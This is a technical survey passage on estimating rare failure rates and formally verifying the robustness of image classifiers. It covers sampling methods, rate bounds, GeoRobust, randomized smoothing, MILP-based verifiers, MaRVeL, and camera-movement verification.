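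These results show that estimating rare failures doesn't always require gradients, but they probably don't carry over to pixels. The quadratic function depends mainly on two directions and the truss on one, and both have a single failure area. In their tests of prediction accuracy, Breaz and colleagues mostly built their statistical models from about five runs per input variable. At that rate, a colour image would need about 750,000 runs, and fitting such a model to so much data would be a serious problem in itself. Eight scene parameters would need only 40 images, so the approach looks more promising there, if the score is smooth enough for the model to approximate.

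*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses splitting, without gradients, to test whether the failure probability $p$ is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses only the network's outputs to suggest an upper bound on its mean squared error under noise. A failure that happens once in a million inputs hardly affects this average.

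### Failure areas the sampler never visits

An estimate can be far too low even when repeated runs agree closely. Eshra and Papakonstantinou tested several methods on a function of two variables with a failure probability of $1.13 \times 10^{-5}$. One of them, a version of cross-entropy importance sampling, gave an average estimate of $1.92 \times 10^{-8}$ over 500 runs, with a scatter of only 9%. The average was almost 600 times too low because the method had missed the main failure area.

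Splitting can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a region has two failure areas, A with a probability of $10^{-8}$ and B with a probability of $10^{-5}$. The margin falls gradually towards A, but around B it stays high and level, then drops sharply at the edge. With 1,000 starting points, there is a 99% chance that none lands in B. The points with the lowest margins are then all on the slope towards A, so splitting follows them and estimates a failure probability of about $10^{-8}$, a thousand times too low.

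In the other 1% of runs, one point starts in B. It survives the first selection and has about 10 copies at the second level and 100 at the third, where the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is then $0.1^3 = 10^{-3}$, a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is close to the true value, so the method is unbiased, but almost every run is badly wrong. Tit and colleagues describe this kind of underestimation as a well-known problem caused by a small chance of very large estimates.

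Gradients don't lead the sampler to B, because the margin around B is level. If a ridge of high margins separated the two areas, gradients would push points away from the ridge and make crossing it harder. Gradients may help when the margin also slopes down towards the other area, since points that start on that slope can reach the failures faster. Masked gradients don't help in this way, and the sampler behaves much like a random walk that uses twice the computation.

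Underestimation can also happen when a sampler finds the right area but explores it too slowly. This probably happened to the random walk on MNIST, where more moves brought its estimates closer to the reference, and gradients clearly reduced the problem. Tit and colleagues' experiments don't show whether gradients also help samplers find areas they would otherwise miss. Their linear function has only one failure area, and a reference value from the gradient method would leave out any area that the method never visits.

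The chance of landing in B depends on how a tester uses the computation that gradients save. Starting with 128 points instead of 1,000 would reduce that chance from 1% to 0.13%, while using the savings for more starting points would increase it. Breaz and colleagues' method represents the failures with a single bell-shaped distribution, which can underestimate the failure rate if there are several failure areas, so they suggest using a mixture of distributions instead.

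The simplest safeguard is to run plain sampling as well, since its $3/N$ limit covers every failure area, including those splitting misses. In the example, a million random points would hit B about ten times and show that $10^{-8}$ was far too low. If the network classified all million correctly, the tester could report the splitting estimate with an upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Lowering that limit to $10^{-9}$ would take three billion passes, about 35 days at 1,000 images per second.

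## Proving that a region holds no failure

A region is robust in the strictest sense only if the network gives the right answer at every point in it. Three billion correct answers in a row can't prove this, because they are still consistent with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$. Adding gradients at the same points doesn't prove it either.

Suppose a tester evaluates a network at every 6° of azimuth from 0° to 60°. Each time the score is 0.99 and its slope is zero, so the score looks level. But the function

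$$f(u) = 0.99 - 0.98\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi u}{6}\right),$$

with $u$ in degrees, has the same eleven scores and the same eleven slopes, and it falls to 0.01 halfway between neighbouring points. Sampling more densely only forces the dips to be narrower. For any finite set of points, there is a function that matches every measured score and gradient and still fails somewhere in between.

### How a rate bound closes the gaps

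A tester can rule out such dips by bounding how fast the score changes. Let $K$ be the most the score can change when every parameter moves by up to one degree. If every parameter is within $h$ degrees of its value at a sampled point, the score is at least the sampled score minus $Kh$.

In the example, every angle is within 3° of a sample. The score therefore stays above one half everywhere if $K$ is below $0.49/3 = 0.163$. The invented function has slopes of up to 0.51 per degree, so this bound excludes it.

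The same reasoning gives the size of the grid needed for a proof. If every sampled score is $s$ and the box is $r$ degrees wide in each of $n$ parameters, the number of points is about

$$\left(\frac{rK}{2\,(s - \tfrac12)}\right)^n.$$

With $s = 0.99$, $K = 0.24$ and a width of 60°, the grid needs 15 values per parameter. That makes 225 points with two parameters and 2.6 billion with eight. Testing all 2.6 billion would take a month at 1,000 images per second. Arranging the points differently helps little. No score is above 1, so a single point can't cover a cube more than 4.2° wide, and eight parameters need at least 1.8 billion points.

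Gradients reduce the number of points to test only if the tester also has a bound on how fast the slope changes, and that bound is no easier to find than $K$. A tester who sees only outputs, or outputs and gradients, has no obvious way to find a $K$ that is certain to hold.

### A rate estimated from samples

GeoRobust, the black-box search in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, estimates the rate from the points it has already tried. It rotates, shifts and scales 2D images, using up to four parameters, to find the lowest margin between the right class and its strongest competitor.

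The search evaluates the margin at the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds and evaluates the new centres. It then divides the pieces that would contain the lowest margin for some value of $K$, so it doesn't need to know $K$ to choose them. Each round divides at least one of the largest remaining pieces, which means that the search eventually reaches every part of the box. The paper proves that after $T$ rounds, the lowest margin found is above the true minimum by less than

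$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum can therefore take up to about $(K/\varepsilon)^n$ rounds, with the same exponent as the grid.

This theorem is sound for any network with a finite $K$, but a tester can't use it to decide when to stop, because $K$ is unknown. In place of $K$, GeoRobust uses the steepest slope between the points it has evaluated. It multiplies this slope by the size of the piece with the lowest margin so far and subtracts the result from that margin. If the difference is above zero, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

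The steepest slope in a sample can be far below the true maximum, a weakness CLEVER shares. If the margin is the same at all the sampled points, the estimated slope is zero, and the image passes even if there is a failure between them. The lowest margin may also be in a different piece from the one GeoRobust checks. The paper proves that rotating, shifting and scaling an image changes its pixels at a limited rate, but it assumes a limit for the network instead of calculating one. It also notes that finding a network's smallest valid $K$ is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

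The query counts show how large the gaps are. With one parameter, GeoRobust used 244 queries on average in the tests on small images, about as many as the 243 points of a full grid at its finest setting. With four parameters, it used about 1,295 queries on ImageNet images, as many as a grid with six values per parameter needs. The rotations in that grid would be almost 7° apart if evenly spaced.

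GeoRobust is very efficient as a search for failures. Under combined transformations that included rotations of up to 20° either way, it counted 46% of images as verified for a ResNet50. The same share survived a grid of 100,000 points, but GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image instead of 251. It also ran on a vision transformer with 300 million weights, where 49.2% of images survived the search but only 40.2% passed the estimated bound. For the 9% in between, the search found no failure, but the estimated slope did not rule one out. Passing the estimated bound is good evidence of robustness, but not a proof.

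### A rate bound from added noise

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier to provide a rate bound that holds for every network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network gives most often to such noisy copies of the image.

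Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the network gives the right class to a noisy copy of the image $x$. When the image changes slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so $q$ can't change much. The worst possible network is right on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to the change, and wrong on the other. For that network, a change of length $d$ reduces $q$ to

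$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the smoothed classifier stays right, for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.977$, the radius is two standard deviations, or 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger ball is safe for every network with that $q$.

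A tester has to estimate $q$ from samples, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $q$ with 99.9% confidence. If the network gets 99,000 of these 100,000 right, the limit is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. If it gets all of them right, the radius is only 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all classified correctly.

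These numbers don't depend on how many inputs the network has, and the tester needs only labels. A ResNet-50 took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The table gives the results for the best noise level at each radius. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each.

| Radius | Correct on the unaltered image | Correct and certified | Noise $\sigma$ |
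|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classifies about 76% of ImageNet images, so the smoothed classifier loses a good deal of accuracy even at the lowest noise level. These results also required training the network on noisy images, which a tester with only query access can't do.

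The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network. Suppose the network fails in a tiny ball around the reference input, and hardly any noisy copies land in it. The smoothed classifier classifies the reference input correctly and the certificate is valid, but the network is wrong at the centre of the certified region. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the developer deploys the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies, each answer took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%.

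The theorem makes no assumptions about the network or the meaning of its inputs, so it also works for scene parameters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10° in azimuth and elevation and the network is right 97.7% of the time under that noise, the certified radius is 20°. Smoothing would avoid the grid's exponential growth with $n$. But for every answer, the smoothed classifier would need pictures from many random angles, which are available from a renderer but not from a single photograph of a real teapot.

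### Gradients of the smoothed classifier

If the tester knows more about $q$ than its value at one image, the certified region can be larger. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, add the gradient of $q$. Although this is a gradient, estimating it takes only labels:

$$\nabla q(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\;\xi\,\big],$$

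where $\xi$ is the noise and the indicator is 1 if the network classifies the noisy copy correctly and 0 otherwise. The tester averages the noise vectors, replacing each one that led to a wrong answer with zero. No backward pass is necessary, and the formula works even if the network's own gradient is zero everywhere.

Measuring the gradient of $q$ can increase the safe radius because it rules out some of the networks that the basic certificate has to allow for. In the worst case, the network has a flat boundary and $q$ has the steepest gradient possible for its value. If the measured gradient is smaller, the real network is not this worst case, and the safe radius is larger. When $q = 0.9$ and the gradient is zero, the formulas give a radius of 1.64σ instead of 1.28σ. When $q = 0.99$ and the gradient is zero, the radius increases less, from 2.33σ to 2.58σ.

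The region also changes from a ball to a shape that extends furthest in the direction in which $q$ rises and least in the opposite direction. As the gradient approaches its maximum length, the region grows to cover almost everything on the correct side of the flat boundary. The radius that holds in every direction depends only on $q$ and the length of the gradient, which is much easier to estimate than its direction. Even so, simple averages needed too many samples, so Mohapatra and colleagues had to design more efficient estimators.

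They report large gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the limit applies to the sum of all the pixel changes, or when an attacker can change only one colour channel. The gains for the ordinary radius were smaller. They also prove that all the derivatives of $q$ at a single image determine $q$ everywhere. The narrow dips that sampling misses in an ordinary network can't occur in a smoothed one, because the noise blurs them.

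### What a verifier does

Proving something about the network itself requires a verifier, which has full access and gets its bounds from the weights. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and the margin

$$m = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The lowest margin is 0.5, at either end of the range, so the network is right everywhere. The simplest verifier passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so this verifier can guarantee only that the margin is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. It can't decide whether the network is robust, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units never output 1 for the same input.

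Splitting the problem into cases removes the uncertainty. Where $x$ is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the margin is $1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5. Where $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the same bound holds. The two cases cover every input in the region, so they prove that it holds no failure.

An incomplete verifier uses bounds like the first one (usually tighter versions, with sloping lines instead of constant limits) and may return "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has either proved the region safe or found a misclassified input. Each ReLU unit that could be either on or off within the region can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*.

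Another way to write the cases is as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard optimisation software can solve. Let $t$ be the value entering a ReLU unit, $z$ its output, and $L$ and $U$ limits on $t$ from a quick first pass, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive. A switch $d$, which is 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge t, \qquad z \le U d, \qquad z \le t - L(1-d).$$

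With $d = 1$ the constraints force $z = t$, and with $d = 0$ they force $z = 0$. The solver minimises the margin over all inputs in the box and all settings of the switches. It returns the lowest margin and an input that attains it.

### Growing a box from its weakest points

MaRVeL uses the inputs with the lowest margin to grow a box that a verifier has proved safe. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) call these inputs the weakest points of the box in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*. The box has separate lower and upper bounds for each input value, usually a pixel.

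1. Start with a box that contains only the reference input.
2. Run a fast incomplete verifier to rule out the classes that can't win anywhere in the box. For each remaining class, solve the mixed-integer program and record the weakest points.
3. If the box is safe, save it. Otherwise, go back to the last safe box and freeze every bound that a misclassified weakest point had crossed.
4. Compute the gradient of the margin at the weakest points, with one forward and one backward pass for each. Give the points with the lowest margins the most weight.
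5. Move the bounds that aren't frozen a small step in the direction that increases the size of the box plus $\lambda$ times its lowest margin, and return to step 2.

The size term pushes every bound outwards. The margin term moves the lower and upper bounds of each input together, away from the weakest points. The search ends when every bound is frozen, or when $\lambda$, which shrinks if progress slows, becomes too small. It returns the last safe box, so a misleading gradient can make the result smaller than necessary but not wrong.

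The paper follows one search on a network with two inputs, starting from the point (0.075, 0.93). After 25 steps, the box has reached 1, the highest value the second input can take. At step 89, the verifier finds a misclassified input at (0.88, 0.649), and the search freezes the right and lower bounds. At step 90, the verifier finds another at (0.055, 0.649), and the search freezes the left bound. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first input and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. Its average width is 7% below that of the best possible box.

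OIR_W also takes gradients inside a growing box, but only at its corners. Checking every corner would be impossible for a digit image with 784 pixels, because the box has $2^{784}$ of them, while the verifier typically returns only a few weakest points. More importantly, those points can be anywhere in the box. In the disc-shaped hole example, where the corners miss the hole, a verifier that could handle the scene would return a point in the disc as soon as the box's right edge entered it. The search would freeze that edge at about 10 units and extend the other three to 30, producing a 40 by 60 unit box with no failures. The gradient contributes nothing here, since the verifier finds the hole and the freezing rule avoids it.

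### How much larger the boxes are

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL with two earlier methods, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues and to Li and colleagues. They used a synthetic dataset with two inputs, for which a grid search could find the best possible box. MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the best box's average width, while the earlier methods' boxes had at most 26%.

The table gives average widths for some of the image networks. The boxes of equal width have the same range for every pixel, and the verifier in that column is the one MaRVeL uses.

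| Network | Neurons | Earlier methods | Equal width for every pixel | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.026–0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 500 | 0.014–0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 800 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,368 | not tested | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Across all the fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes were 5.1 times as wide as those of the earlier methods, and the search took 19.9 times as long, about 34 minutes on average. Much of the gain comes from the verifier. When the boxes had the same width for every pixel, replacing the earlier methods' verifier with MaRVeL's made them 3.3 times as wide. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also report that freezing bounds instead of stopping at the first unsafe box made MaRVeL's boxes 1.8 times as wide.

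The experiment doesn't measure what the gradient adds, because the earlier methods follow gradients too. They compute them from a linear approximation of the network, while MaRVeL uses the network itself. A fair test would keep the verifier and the freezing rule, and compare MaRVeL's steps with steps that push every free bound outwards. The gradients add little to the running time, because a forward and a backward pass through such a small network take a tiny fraction of a second, while the verifier can run for up to 100 seconds on each remaining class.

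*VeNuS* (2022) describes a system that could allow a similar comparison. One version uses only the verifier's output to decide where the box can expand. The other extends the verifier to compute the gradient of its analysis. The abstract gives one set of results for the whole system, so they don't show which version does better. The boxes were on average 1.28 times as wide as boxes with the same width in every dimension, and contained $10^{407}$ times as many distinct images. The second figure is so much larger because counts of images grow very quickly with the number of pixels. Widening all 3,072 ranges of a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of 1.28 would multiply the count by about $10^{329}$.

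MaRVeL's largest network has 4,368 neurons, while the first layer of ResNet50 alone has about 800,000 outputs. The proven boxes also get very narrow as the networks grow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average width of 0.005 spans little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

### Faster searches for the largest safe radius

A tester who wants the same range for every pixel only has to find one number, the radius, by running a verifier at a series of radii. Verifiers normally start from scratch at each radius. Elsaleh and colleagues save time by recording combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has shown to be impossible. If two units can't both be on anywhere in a large box, they can't both be on in a smaller box inside it, so the verifier can skip that combination when it checks the smaller box.

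Reusing what the verifier has already ruled out suits a search by repeated halving. Suppose the verifier finds a failure at a radius of 0.10 and proves 0.05 safe. The next radius is 0.075. Its box lies inside the box for 0.10, so everything the verifier ruled out at 0.10 still applies. What it ruled out at 0.05 doesn't carry over, because the new box is larger. MaRVeL would benefit less, since each of its boxes usually contains most of the one before. Elsaleh and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.9 times across three kinds of task, including the search for the largest radius. This is useful, but it doesn't make much larger networks feasible when each undecided unit can double the work.

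Describing the region with fewer parameters helps more. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, which proves robustness to changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. A change in brightness shifts all the pixels together, so a box that lets every pixel vary independently contains many images that no brightness setting could produce. A verifier may fail to prove such a box safe, or may find a failure that a brightness change can't cause. VeeP therefore splits the brightness range into short steps and submits each to a verifier. It chooses the length of the next step based on how long the earlier proofs took and how narrowly they succeeded, without using the network's gradients.

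With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP proved on average at least 96% of the largest provable range and took 29 minutes. Using steps of equal length instead proved 73% in 62 minutes. The networks included ResNets for CIFAR-10 and an AlexNet for ImageNet, all far larger than MaRVeL's.

### Moving the camera

Verifying a change of camera angle is harder than verifying a change in brightness, because the verifier also needs bounds on how the picture changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes MetaRoom, a benchmark of camera movements in indoor scenes. The networks have four or six layers, take colour images of 32 by 56 pixels and distinguish 20 classes. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025° either way, so covering a 40° turn would take 80,000 separate proofs. The benchmark gives each pixel's lowest and highest value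 during the movement and lets all the pixels vary independently, which probably explains why the movements have to be so small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the same two networks and image size.

Tighter bounds on the picture should allow larger movements. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens them with a rate bound, which it calculates rather than estimating from samples as GeoRobust does. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to a camera moving in three dimensions. It derives bounds on the pixels from an exact formula for each pixel's value at a given camera position, and applies the method to a classifier for airport runways.

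A homography describes how the picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, so this method suits a runway but not a teapot, whose handle can disappear behind its body as the camera turns. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six parameters of a camera's position and orientation, but for a different task. It calculates from an image a guaranteed range for where the camera was.

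For much larger systems, such as robots that act on camera images, recent work offers statistical guarantees. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) samples camera offsets from a box spanning three rotations and three shifts, and measures how much each offset changes the robot's movements. The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn offset, not to every offset in the box.
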